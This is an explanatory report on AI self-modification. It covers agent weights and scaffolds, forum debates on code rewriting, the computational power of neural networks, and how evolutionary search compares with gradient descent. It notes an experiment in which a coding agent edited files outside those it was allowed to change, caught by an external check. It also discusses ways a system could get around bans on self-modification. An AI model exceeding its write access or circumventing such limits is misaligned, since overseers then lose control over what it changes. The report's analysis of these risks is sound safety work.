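# Does excluding evolutionary search limit an AI system's capacity to modify itself?

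## What does it mean for an AI system to modify itself?

An AI system modifies itself when its own operation changes the parts that determine its later behaviour. A chess program that plays a thousand games against itself and then adjusts the numbers it uses to value positions has modified itself, whereas making a move changes only the board. Researchers took up the idea early. Around 1950, Alan Turing proposed a "child machine" that a teacher would shape by reward and punishment. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 improved with play. In 1966, I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

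A system that changes itself may stop being the system its designers tested, so some designers have hoped to build AI that could change itself only a little. They usually hope to do this by leaving out genetic algorithms, which breed new versions of a program by variation and selection, or the program's ability to rewrite its own code. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky listed ways to wipe out the human species with AI that he considered easier than making AI friendly. One was directed evolution, his example of self-modification that keeps no fixed goal. The next was a system that improves itself without evolution, by near-certain deduction, and keeps its goal, but whose programmers misunderstood the goal they gave it.

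### The parts that can change

Today's AI agents consist of a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) and the software that lets it run commands, search files, and keep notes. Four parts of an agent can change, and they differ in who changes them and how long the changes last.

Source code is the written instructions that define the network's architecture, its training and how computers run it. Engineers and AI systems change it by editing files, and an edit lasts until the files are edited again. Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebases, and that human review of this code had become a bottleneck.

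Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Developers start and stop the training procedure, and the changed weights last for as long as anyone keeps the file. Many agents run on a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. Whether a change of weights counts as self-modification depends on where the training signal comes from. When a laboratory trains a network on text that its staff collected, the laboratory is modifying the network. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an arrangement in which an agent works on tasks and an optimisation procedure outside the agent updates the weights, using the agent's own attempts and judgements as training data. The agent's behaviour then influences its weights, although the agent does not change them directly.

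The scaffold is everything around a trained model that lets it act as an agent. Ren and colleagues divide it into prompts (standing instructions to the model), memory with its rules for storing and retrieving, tools with their interfaces, and control logic such as scheduling and safety constraints. Developers write the first version, but an agent with write access can then edit the scaffold itself, and its edits carry over from one task to the next. Such changes are quicker than training and easier to undo. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose whole scaffold is kept in one code repository, with components for the main agent, the tool protocol, the command line, the file editor, the prompt and some utilities. The agent can rewrite this code while the language model stays the same.

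Working context is the information available to the model during a task, such as the conversation so far, a half-finished plan and cached results of earlier computation. Each user message, tool output and sentence the model writes changes it. The software usually discards or resets it when the task ends. If the agent saves a note to a file and loads it again next week, that note is stored memory and belongs to the scaffold, even if the same text also appeared in the conversation.

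The survey represents this as A = (θ, Σ), where A is the agent, θ (theta) the weights and Σ (sigma) the scaffold. Training takes the agent from (θ₁, Σ) to (θ₂, Σ). Rewriting a prompt or a tool takes it from (θ, Σ₁) to (θ, Σ₂). The working context is a separate state, X, because it does not outlast the task. The notation has no symbol for the code that defines and trains the network, which can mislead newcomers. When researchers report that a coding agent rewrites "its own source code", they generally mean that it changes Σ, while the network's architecture and training code stay the same.

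### Two ways to find a change

Evolutionary search keeps a set of candidates, makes varied copies of them, tests the copies, and uses the results to select which ones to vary next. Genetic algorithms, which John Holland set out in a 1975 book, are the best-known kind. They typically encode each candidate as a string of symbols, alter symbols at random and splice together strings from two parents. Researchers in the 1980s applied the same procedure to whole programs. The candidates can be anything that a computer can copy, alter and score, including the layout of a neural network. NEAT, a method Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, enlarges a network's structure while selecting for performance. Some evolutionary searches also keep an archive of earlier versions, so that later rounds can restart from an old candidate. Selection requires only a score for each candidate,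 so the method can work even when nobody knows why a candidate did well.

Gradient descent adjusts the numerical weights of a network. It runs the network on examples, measures the error, and calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change that error. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats. It works on one network throughout, not a population. Because the calculation needs quantities that can vary smoothly, ordinary gradient descent does not add layers or edit code.

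Evolutionary search is a method of choosing changes, whereas code rewriting is a kind of change. Evolutionary search can adjust a network's weights without altering any code, and an agent can edit its own code without generating a population of variants. A designer who rules out both has therefore made two separate decisions, and either could matter without the other.

### The claim at its strongest

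Suppose a designer builds a system that learns by gradient descent, with no genetic algorithm and no means of rewriting its code. People wrote the source code that sets the number of layers, the connections between them, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, and the measure of error. However long the system trains, only its weights change, within a design that people fixed and can read. An evolutionary search over designs, or a program that can rewrite its own code, might produce a component that nobody specified, but adjusting weights cannot. On this view, such a system may learn a great deal but cannot change in the way that worries people.

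In their survey, Ren and colleagues do not call Samuel's checkers program or the perceptron, an early neural network, fully self-improving, because the architecture and learning algorithm stayed fixed while behaviour improved. True self-improvement, they write, requires a system to inspect and rewrite its own operational logic, heuristics or learning algorithms. But the survey also counts weight updates from an agent's own experience as one of the two main routes to self-improvement, even though the architecture can stay fixed and the optimiser can sit outside the agent. The designer's exclusions therefore prevent nearly all self-improvement under the first standard, but leave one of the main routes open under the second.

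### The argument on LessWrong

Users of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, debated the same distinction years earlier. In the forum's welcome thread for 2012, commenters discussed whether the human inability to rewrite our own minds tells us anything about an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to handle any kind of problem. One thought it does not, because nobody designed humans to modify themselves, whereas the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, assumed that any general AI would be designed to do so. Another then asked how self-modification differs from learning at all.

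The answer distinguished learning from self-modification by what a program can access. A program learns when it collects the data it uses by interacting with something outside it. It modifies itself when it can read and write its own source code, and so can change its decision-making algorithm as well as the data that the algorithm uses. Another commenter objected that this assumes a sharp distinction between code and data, when pieces of code can serve as data. The commenter conceded that if a system preserves the distinction and its code has not changed, it is reasonable to say that it has learned without modifying itself. Applying the definition therefore depends on whether a given system preserves the distinction, which is a technical question for neural networks. The definition also oddly implies that a network has only learned even if its weights have changed so much that it behaves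 like a different program.

The later, sharper dispute arose in a thread about a poll on AI progress, probably the one for which Müller and Bostrom (2014) invited public answers in *Questionnaire*. If so, the thread dates from about July 2014, the date on their form. One commenter held that self-modification is inseparable from most designs for general AI, because such systems think by running and altering procedures they have built themselves, and that switching it off would be a lobotomy. The commenter added that even a general system built without code rewriting would sooner or later learn or stumble upon a self-modifying way of thinking, if necessary by using its memory to store and run programs. By "source code" the commenter meant the system's encodings of its own thought processes, not its C++ files, and expected the system to edit those encodings and also adjust weights.

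The opponent accepted that an AI whose core design involves no self-rewriting could still rewrite itself if its operators let it. The opponent compared such a system to nuclear fuel wrapped in graphite, as opposed to bare blocks of plutonium just short of critical mass. Having to invent self-modification from scratch, the opponent argued, would seriously impede a machine when it matters, before it becomes superintelligent. The other side answered that leaving out self-modification does not solve the safety problem by itself. The opponent replied that it would still help.

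The two commenters disagreed less than they seemed to think. The first was arguing about what a general system could eventually arrive at, and the second about how hard it would be to get there and how soon it could happen, so they could both be right about the same machine. Neither had much evidence, since no general AI existed to examine, and the first commenter didn't estimate how long a system would need.

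A third exchange, of uncertain date, began with a proposal to spend a century or so with AIs that cannot modify themselves, or at least to put some of their code behind a hard barrier. Someone asked what would count as self-modification, since a person who makes a promise or learns a fact behaves differently afterwards and so has perhaps modified themselves. One reply restricted the term to structural changes, leaving out beliefs, memories, body movements and everyday metabolism, and suggested that designers could list safe kinds of change. The four-part division gives a more definite answer for an AI agent, because the answer depends on where the agent puts the fact. An agent that reads a fact during a task has changed its working context, X, and the change normally ends with the task. An agent that saves the fact to a memory that later tasks will load has changed Σ, which is self-modification,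 though often a trivial case. The survey is less strict. Its formal definition of self-improvement excludes changes to X, but its historical chapter describes learning from context as self-improvement over a short horizon.

### Possible, findable, permitted

Much of the disagreement on the forum came from confusing three questions, which the following chapters treat separately. The first is which changes are possible. The answer is the search space, the set of all versions of a system that a given method of change could in principle produce, however unlikely. The commenter who expected a general system to find its way to self-modification was making a claim about this set, and also assumed that the system would search it for long enough.

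A large search space does not guarantee that a search will easily find useful changes. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, stored its own problem-solving rules in a form that it could generate, edit and test, so it could make a wide range of changes. But Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned the rules that led nowhere. The survey, which he co-authored, repeats this criticism. Earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, whereas a language model can propose an edit in ordinary language and then write it. Ren and colleagues say this reduces the search space for workable modifications. In this report's terms, the set of possible programs is as large as before, but the search starts from much better guesses.

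A system's permission to modify itself depends on its write access, meaning which components it has the authority and the technical means to alter. In the third LessWrong exchange, one commenter wanted to forbid an AI to change its own reward rules. Another mockingly asked how anyone would stop it, and whether the plan was to put a negative term in its reward function. The objection is sound, since a prohibition written into the reward rules is only as secure as the rules themselves. A check can instead run outside the agent's control. In one run of the coding-agent experiment by Ren, Rong and colleagues, a fixed script examined 48 edits that the agent had made to copies of its own scaffold, and rejected seven. Six of the rejections were false alarms from a type check. The seventh edit was rejected because it reached outside the files that the agent was allowed to change, although the agent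 had been technically able to make it.

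## Is changing parameters different from changing code?

A designer who forbids a system to rewrite its code expects the fixed code to limit what training can do to the weights. This is true for a very small network, and a reader can check it by hand.

A threshold unit is one of the simplest artificial neurons. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a further adjustable number, the bias. It outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise:

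output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, and 0 if not

When both weights are 1, a bias of −1.5 makes the unit compute AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing the bias to −0.5 makes it compute OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1.

| Inputs | Total, bias −1.5 | Output (AND) | Total, bias −0.5 | Output (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
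| 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Changing one number made the unit perform a different logical operation, even though the code stayed the same. Changing parameters can therefore switch a system to a different algorithm as well as tune its current one, but only to an algorithm that the code allows.

A single unit cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Inputs 0, 0 must give 0, so b cannot be above zero. Inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 must each give 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since −b is at least zero, the total for inputs 1, 1 is above zero, so the unit outputs 1 where XOR requires 0. A single unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs, but no amount of training will make it compute the other two, XOR and its opposite.

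An engineer can remove the limit by editing the code to add a hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output. One hidden unit computes OR and another computes AND, using the numbers in the table. The output unit gives the OR result a weight of 1 and the AND result a weight of −1, and has a bias of −0.5. Its total is −0.5 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when exactly one is, and 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 when both are, so the network computes XOR.

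The larger network has nine adjustable numbers, which can be set to produce any of the sixteen functions. Going from AND to XOR used to need a code edit and now needs only new weights. So how much a ban on code edits prevents depends on which functions the original code could already compute. A designer could keep that set of functions small, a safeguard that a later chapter examines, but a large language model has billions of weights and nobody can list the functions it could compute.

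### When the fixed code is an interpreter

The limit almost disappears if the fixed code is an interpreter, a program that reads instructions from memory and carries them out. Alan Turing described the extreme case in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a fixed table. For each state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state. Turing showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other without changing its own table, if the tape holds a description of the other machine's table.

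Stored-program computers put this into practice by keeping instructions in the same memory as numbers. A very small interpreter is enough to show the effect. It works through a numbered list of lines and knows four instructions:

```
INC r      add 1 to register r
DEC r      subtract 1 from register r
JZ r, n    if register r holds 0, go to line n
HALT       stop
```

A register is a memory cell that holds a whole number. Load this program, with 3 in register A, 2 in register B and 0 in register Z:

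```
1  JZ  B, 5
2  DEC B
3  INC A
4  JZ  Z, 1
5  HALT
```

Each pass takes 1 from B and adds 1 to A. Line 4 always jumps back, because Z always holds 0. After two passes B holds 0 and the program stops with 5 in A, so the interpreter has added 3 and 2. If we replace line 3 with DEC A and start again from the same numbers, A ends at 1, so the interpreter has subtracted 2 from 3 without any change to its own code.

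The program can make this change itself, without any edit to the interpreter. Suppose memory stores INC as the number 1 and DEC as the number 2, and that INC can act on any cell, including the cells that hold the program. An instruction that adds 1 to the first cell of line 3 turns the INC there into DEC. If the program runs that instruction before entering the loop, it subtracts, although it was an addition program when it was loaded. Whether the program can rewrite itself therefore depends on which cells INC has write access to.

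To save memory, early programmers often wrote programs that altered their own instructions. When later operating systems protected the memory that held instructions, programmers stored the address of a routine in ordinary memory and had the program change that address instead. The program could still change its behaviour without altering its instructions.

Denying a program access to its own source code also doesn't make any computation impossible in a general-purpose language, though it may make a computation slower or harder to find. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for any computation that takes a program's text as input, some program performs that computation on its own text, without opening any file. And a language whose programs can inspect themselves can't compute anything that a general-purpose language without that feature can't, because someone can write an interpreter for it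 in the other language.

### Can a neural network be an interpreter?

A network with fixed weights can run different programs if someone chooses the weights for that purpose. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) worked out weights that let a 13-layer transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, run programs supplied in its input. The input holds both the instructions and the memory they act on, and a loop feeds the output back in. With the same weights, the network can emulate a calculator, a small linear algebra library, and learning algorithms that use back-propagation, the standard way to compute gradients. *Loom* (2026) describes a similar design in which the weights are the same for every program and the program is stored in a fixed-size block of state. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single finite-size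 transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt selects what such a network computes, as the bias did for the threshold unit, but the choice is now among all programs.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist under certain assumptions about precision, memory and the number of steps. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

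Recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, came first. In 1992, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size is Turing-complete if its values can have any number of digits and it can run for any number of steps. As *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains, a few units can then hold a whole tape, however long it grows. In a simplified decimal version, 0.101 stands for the symbols 1, 0, 1. Multiplying by ten gives 1.01, whose whole part is the first symbol. Dividing 0.101 by ten instead leaves the first decimal place free for a new symbol at the front. Two such numbers, one for each side of the tape head, make a working tape.

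A real network has a fixed number of digits, so its tape soon runs out. It also usually performs a fixed amount of computation for each input symbol. Under these two restrictions, according to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), recurrent networks of threshold units recognise only regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. They can tell whether a string has an even number of 1s, but not whether its brackets match when they can be nested to any depth. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) reaches a similar result by counting configurations. A simple recurrent network with k units has at most 2ᵏ of them, or 1,024 for ten units. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) cites proofs that recurrent networks of limited precision become Turing-complete when they have a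 memory or stack that can grow.

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) extended Siegelmann and Sontag's approach to the transformer and showed that it needs no external memory. Later proofs let the transformer write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and read them back, so that the text serves as the tape. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, made the assumptions more realistic by studying transformers that round numbers as real ones do and use softmax attention, the usual method of taking a weighted average over the input. The depth and width such a network needs to imitate a Turing machine for up to t steps grow in proportion to the logarithm of t, so raising the limit from a million steps to a billion increases both by only about half. They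 calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens (words or pieces of words).

Each of those networks can handle computations only up to a certain length, and longer ones need a larger network. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, object that nobody uses a whole family of transformers in practice, and prove that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete. It cannot even evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. Because of rounding, the signals that mark positions in the text repeat, and very small attention values become zero. More digits would not fully solve the problem, because even with unlimited precision, changing one symbol of an input of length n changes the final output by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, where L is the number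 of layers. For two layers, this bound is 500 times smaller at a million symbols than at a thousand. If the network must prefer its answer by some fixed margin, no single symbol can change the answer on a long enough input, even when the correct answer depends on that symbol.

The proofs are compatible because those that keep a transformer's size fixed usually let its precision grow with the length of the text. Brösamle and Eckstein know of only one proof for a softmax transformer whose size and weights both stay fixed. In that proof, the transformer needs precision proportional to the running time of the machine it imitates, and it takes exponentially many steps.

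No physical network is Turing-complete, then, but neither is a laptop, because its memory is also finite. A laptop is still a general-purpose computer because it can run any program that fits. The limit would reassure a designer only if it ruled out the computations that worry people, and Brösamle and Eckstein's figures suggest that finite precision, at least, doesn't rule them out. Qiao and colleagues define an agent made of finite-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools, running in a loop. They prove that for any Turing machine, some such agent does the same computation, provided its memory can grow as needed. Working out what a network can compute on its own therefore doesn't establish what it can compute with a notes file.

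A better reason for doubt is that training may never find the weights that a proof shows to exist. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* says gradient methods are unlikely to learn constructions that depend on arbitrary precision. Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether training finds the weights that theory promises by teaching small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that periodically summarised their work and continued from the summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the whole text failed once it passed a certain length. Making these models larger helped, as the theory predicted, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. They add that transformers are hard to train on some tasks that their own theorem covers. So the first commenter in the LessWrong dispute was broadly right about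 what a network's weights could encode, but the opponent's doubt about how soon a system would reach such weights remains unresolved.

### What is a network's source code?

If a network can hold programs, it's unclear what counts as its source code. One LessWrong commenter applied the term to the code that builds, trains and runs the network, and compared the weights to compiled code, which computers execute and people rarely read. Another commenter said that deep learning doesn't separate code from data, because the weights mix the two. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021), a forum post, calls the network's circuit architecture its source code and describes it as at least as powerful as ordinary code.

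What the two kinds of change are called matters less than how easily people can inspect them. An engineer can usually read a ten-line code edit and say what it does, but a weight update changes an enormous number of unlabeled values. The commenter who saw no division between code and data also concluded that verifying that a weight change preserves some property, such as the system's values, would probably be about as complex as the weights themselves. A ban on code edits therefore confines all change to the weights, the part of the system that people find hardest to inspect.

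### Koch's four regimes

Whether a change is to code or to parameters is thus a poor guide to how deep it goes. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts changes by which of three roles the changed part plays. Functional rules, such as a network's weights, constrain what the system does. Modification mechanisms change those rules, as an optimiser does when it turns errors into weight changes. Evaluation criteria, such as the loss function that measures error in training, determine whether a change was good. The deepest part a change reaches determines its regime.

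| Regime | What changes | Human example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed | Only the current state | A reflex response during a brief episode | A machine that follows a fixed table |
| 2. Local | A low-level rule | A stronger association between two events | A weight update, if the optimiser is part of the system |
| 3. Structural | A control rule or a modification mechanism | A switch to a new rule for sorting cards | A search over architectures, if the search program is part of the system |
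| 4. Evaluative | The evaluation criterion | A change in preferences | No uncontroversial current example |

The depth of a change does not depend on whether the system represents what it is changing. Koch calls a change reflexive if the system's own representation of the target, or of the mechanism, helps to cause the change. For example, a person who notices that a study method is failing and deliberately replaces it makes a reflexive change. A change that happens without such a representation is blind, but it can still be structural. A representation may also have no effect. Koch points out that a universal Turing machine can simulate a description of itself without gaining any means of changing itself, so the ability to run any program is not enough for self-modification.

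The small interpreter fits this scheme well. Changes to the numbers in A and B during a run are ordinary activity in regime 1. When the program turns INC into DEC in its own loop, it changes a local rule. But the same write to the same kind of memory cell would be structural if the altered line belonged to a routine that selects which other lines to rewrite.

Weights can play both roles in the same way. Koch discusses a 2016 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which an outside algorithm trained a recurrent network until the network's own activity carried out a second learning procedure. Koch places the operation of this inner procedure in regime 2 as long as the procedure stays fixed. By his definitions, though, a weight update that changed the procedure would be structural if the outside algorithm counted as part of the system, so banning code edits does not by itself keep changes local.

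Koch also proposes a behavioural test for telling the regimes apart. After a local change, a system should do a task differently but learn new tasks much as before. After a structural change, the way it learns should change across several tasks. He reports no experiments, so it is unknown how clearly the test would separate cases in a large network.

### Is gradient descent already self-modification?

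Koch's "if the optimiser is part of the system" decides the classification of gradient descent. Each training step applies the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ is the set of weights at step t, L is the loss function, ∇L shows how the loss would change as each weight increases, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. The weights are the functional rules, the update is the mechanism, and the loss is the criterion. A training program outside the network carries out the update. Taken alone, then, the network undergoes modification and does not modify itself. The network and the training program together do modify themselves, locally and blindly. Koch insists that whoever makes the claim should state which system they mean, and warns that drawing a wider boundary changes the subject of the claim without giving the network any new ability. Other authors use the word more freely: *Utility-Learning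 Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) finds "constrained forms of self-modification" throughout contemporary machine learning.

Two participants in the LessWrong discussion *Another take on agent foundations* had disagreed about this. One argued that unilateral modification is already the standard approach, asking what checks anyone puts on gradient descent as it changes parameter values, and expected researchers to continue this way as they made bolder kinds of changes. The participant noted that complex animals survive only because they have mechanisms that correct cancers. EURISKO, Lenat's rule-editing program, had in effect given itself cancer, and its programmer had to notice that it had died and restart it.

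The other participant did not regard gradient descent as self-modification, but thought the term might apply if a system had learned when to run gradient descent on itself and which data to use. A later chapter discusses this possibility. The participant also excluded meta-learning, in which a system is meant to learn how to learn, arguing that the system picks neither the data nor the target of the updates and learns only how to perform a task. The experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against that last claim, because their network acquired a way of learning.

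They also disagreed about how much harm an unchecked change would do. The sceptic of the label said that errors in a learning system usually make it perform worse and seldom make it do something drastically different. OpenAI Five, a set of game-playing bots, had a bug that penalised them for reaching level 25, but they still did well. A capable system could try a change on a copy of itself, notice any loss of performance and undo the change. The worried participant asked whether this would work for changes to the part that makes or evaluates changes, for example if two errors cancelled out and the system repaired only one. The sceptic replied that the system would notice at once, but conceded that checking afterwards would fail badly if a change transformed the system's behaviour.

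Koch's boundary settles the argument over the word, and each participant was right about a different system. As for checks, ordinary gradient descent does not test new weights before adopting them. Engineers check later, by running tests on saved copies of the network. Individual updates are therefore unchecked, as the worried participant said, but the training run as a whole is checked. The OpenAI Five example is weaker than it looks, because people found the fault and it did limited damage. Nobody would have a reason to undo a change that left every measured score intact.

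EURISKO could damage its own ability to improve because it stored the rules for revising rules with its other rules. In ordinary training, a weight update does not change the files that contain the optimiser and the loss function. However badly a run goes, the engineers still have a working training program and the earlier weights they saved, unless someone has given the trained model write access to those files.

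## What does evolutionary search do that other search methods cannot?

A ban on evolutionary search removes one way of finding changes to a system. It prevents little if another method can find the same changes with similar resources, so judging the ban's effect requires comparing the methods step by step.

### A genetic algorithm, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to choose which of six optional layers a neural network should have. A genetic algorithm would proceed in roughly the order that *Multiobjective grammar-based genetic programming applied to the study of asthma and allergy* gives for the standard method:

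1. The engineer chooses an encoding, a way to write each candidate as a string. Here 101100 stands for a network with layers 1, 3 and 4.
2. The program creates a population of random strings, say fifty.
3. It builds and tests the network that each string describes and records a score, known in the field as fitness.
4. It selects parents, favouring strings with high scores.
5. It recombines pairs of parents by cutting both at the same place and swapping the ends. Cutting 101100 and 011010 in the middle gives 101010 and 011100. This step is also called crossover.
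6. It mutates the new strings by flipping each bit with a small probability.
7. The new strings replace some or all of the old ones, and the program returns to step 3.

Genetic programming applies the same steps to programs, often in the form of trees. Mutation and crossover can change a tree's shape as well as the numbers in it. *A genetic programming-based ensemble method for long-term electricity demand forecasting* describes the method as a search for both the shape of a model and its coefficients.

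The encoding and the variation operators (recombination and mutation) determine the search space. No string of six bits describes a seventh layer, so selection cannot produce one. The operators can narrow the space further. If every string in the first population starts with 0 and the program only recombines, every descendant also starts with 0. Mutation removes that restriction because it can change the first bit to 1.

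Selection adds no strings to this set, but it determines which strings have offspring and therefore which parts of the space get the most trials. A program that chose parents at random could still reach every string that mutation allows, but its search would not be directed toward better strings. Removing selection makes good changes harder to find without ruling them out, so an engineer who wants to limit which changes are possible should restrict the encoding and the operators instead.

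### A three-bit example

Selection can also lead a search away from the best candidate. Consider strings of three bits with these scores:

| Strings | Score |
|---|---|
| 000 | 2 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| 111 | 3 |

The best string is 111. A hill climber that starts at 000, which scores 2, and flips one bit at a time stays there because all three neighbours score 1. The score is misleading because every step towards 111 except the last lowers it.

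If mutation instead flips each bit independently with probability 1/3, the chance of flipping all three at once is (1/3)³ = 1/27, so the search jumps from 000 to 111 once in 27 tries on average. Large mutations can therefore cross a gap that stops one-bit hill climbing. This doesn't require a population, though, because a program that keeps one candidate and replaces it only with a better one would make the jump just as often.

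Several simpler methods are faster. Steepest hill climbing tests all three neighbours and moves to the best. From any string with two 1s it goes straight to 111, and from any string with one 1 it goes to 000. It succeeds from four of the eight starting points, counting 111 itself, so with random restarts it needs two starts on average. Enumeration, which tries every string in turn, needs at most eight trials, and blind guessing needs eight on average.

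Enumeration soon becomes impractical, because every extra bit doubles the number of strings. Twenty bits allow about a million strings. With fifty bits, a computer that tests a million strings a second would need about 36 years to test them all.

The other methods also do worse if the score stays misleading. In a ten-bit version, all 0s scores 9 and each added 1 lowers the score by a point, except that all 1s scores 10. Steepest hill climbing reaches all 1s from only 11 of the 1,024 starting points. If mutation flips each bit with probability 1/10, jumping from all 0s to all 1s takes ten billion tries on average, while enumeration takes at most 1,024.

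Selection is powerful when partial progress raises the score. Richard Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* with a program that searches for a 28-character line from Shakespeare. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lines. According to *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, holding each correct character fixed between rounds of random typing reduces the search to 43 rounds. A hill climber could use the same information, because each correct letter raises the score.

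Recombination can join good parts of two solutions, which a lone hill climber cannot do because it has only one. Suppose a six-bit string is scored by applying the table above to its first three bits and its last three bits, then adding the results. The strings 111000 and 000111 both score 5, and any one-bit change makes either of them worse. Cutting both in the middle and swapping the ends produces 111111, which scores 6. A random cut falls in the middle one time in five, whereas mutation that flips each bit with probability 1/3 turns either string into 111111 about once in 91 tries.

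This works because each half is a building block, a group of bits that contributes to the score on its own, and because the encoding keeps each block together. If the two blocks occupied the odd and even positions, the parents would be 101010 and 010101, and no single cut could combine them into 111111. *Evolving hard problems*, which used evolution to generate test datasets for genetics, left out recombination because it was unclear what the building blocks would be. An engineer who knows the blocks doesn't need evolution here, since testing every version of each half separately takes at most sixteen trials.

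### Evolution strategies and the gradient

The weights of a network vary smoothly, so the scores of slightly altered copies carry information about which direction is uphill. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, exploit this. The version that OpenAI researchers applied to large networks in 2017 relies on this identity:

∇E[f(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) E[f(θ + σε) ε]

Here θ again stands for the weights, and f is the score, where higher is better. The symbol ε (epsilon) is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number σ sets the size of the noise. E means the average over all draws of ε, and ∇ is the gradient, as before.

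The left side is therefore the direction that most steeply raises the average score of networks scattered randomly around θ. The right side shows how to estimate that direction from scores alone. The method adds noise to the weights, runs the altered network, and multiplies its score by the noise. It does this for many copies, averages the results, and divides by σ. The identity comes from differentiating the bell curve instead of f, so f doesn't need to have a derivative.

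We can check this with a single weight. Let f(θ) = 3θ, with θ = 2 and σ = 0.1. Noise of +1 gives a score of 6.3, and noise of −1 gives 5.7. Multiplying each score by its noise and averaging gives (6.3 − 5.7)/2 = 0.3, and dividing by σ gives 3, the slope of f.

With millions of weights, the gradient estimate is very noisy. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) measured this noise in a network with about 3.3 million weights, trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. With 10,000 altered copies per update, the estimate's correlation with the exact gradient, which ordinary training can compute, averaged only 3.9%. Yet after 2,000 updates the network classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent.

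They then ran gradient descent with enough random noise to produce the same correlation, and its accuracy followed almost the same curve, down to small fluctuations. This noisy gradient descent was quick to run, so they used it to predict that a correlation of 20% would roughly match ordinary training. Evolution needed about 274,000 copies per update to reach 20%. It could follow the gradient, but it took a lot of computation to do so on a task where the exact gradient was available.

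Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a related result for a single network with no population. Their procedure adds a small random change, with standard deviation σ, to every weight and always accepts it if the error does not rise. If the error rises by ΔU, it accepts the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the procedure is. As the changes shrink, the weights follow gradient descent plus random noise, with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the procedure rejects every change that raises the error, the average path still follows the gradient, but its speed no longer depends on the slope's steepness.

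The proof holds for any network architecture, but it does not cover mutations that change the architecture or populations whose members exchange information. Whitelam and colleagues state that those methods do not correspond to simple gradient descent. But for small mutations to a fixed set of weights, a designer who bans evolution and allows gradient descent rules out little more than a slower way of doing the same thing.

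### Evolving the weights of language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to every weight of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Researchers had assumed for years that evolution could not handle networks with billions of weights. Each update used only 30 altered copies of the model. To save memory, the program stored the random seed for each copy's noise and regenerated the noise when needed.

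They compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning, which samples a model's answers and uses gradients to make rewarded answers more likely. In the task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models they tested. For GRPO, it shows the better of two settings.

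| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

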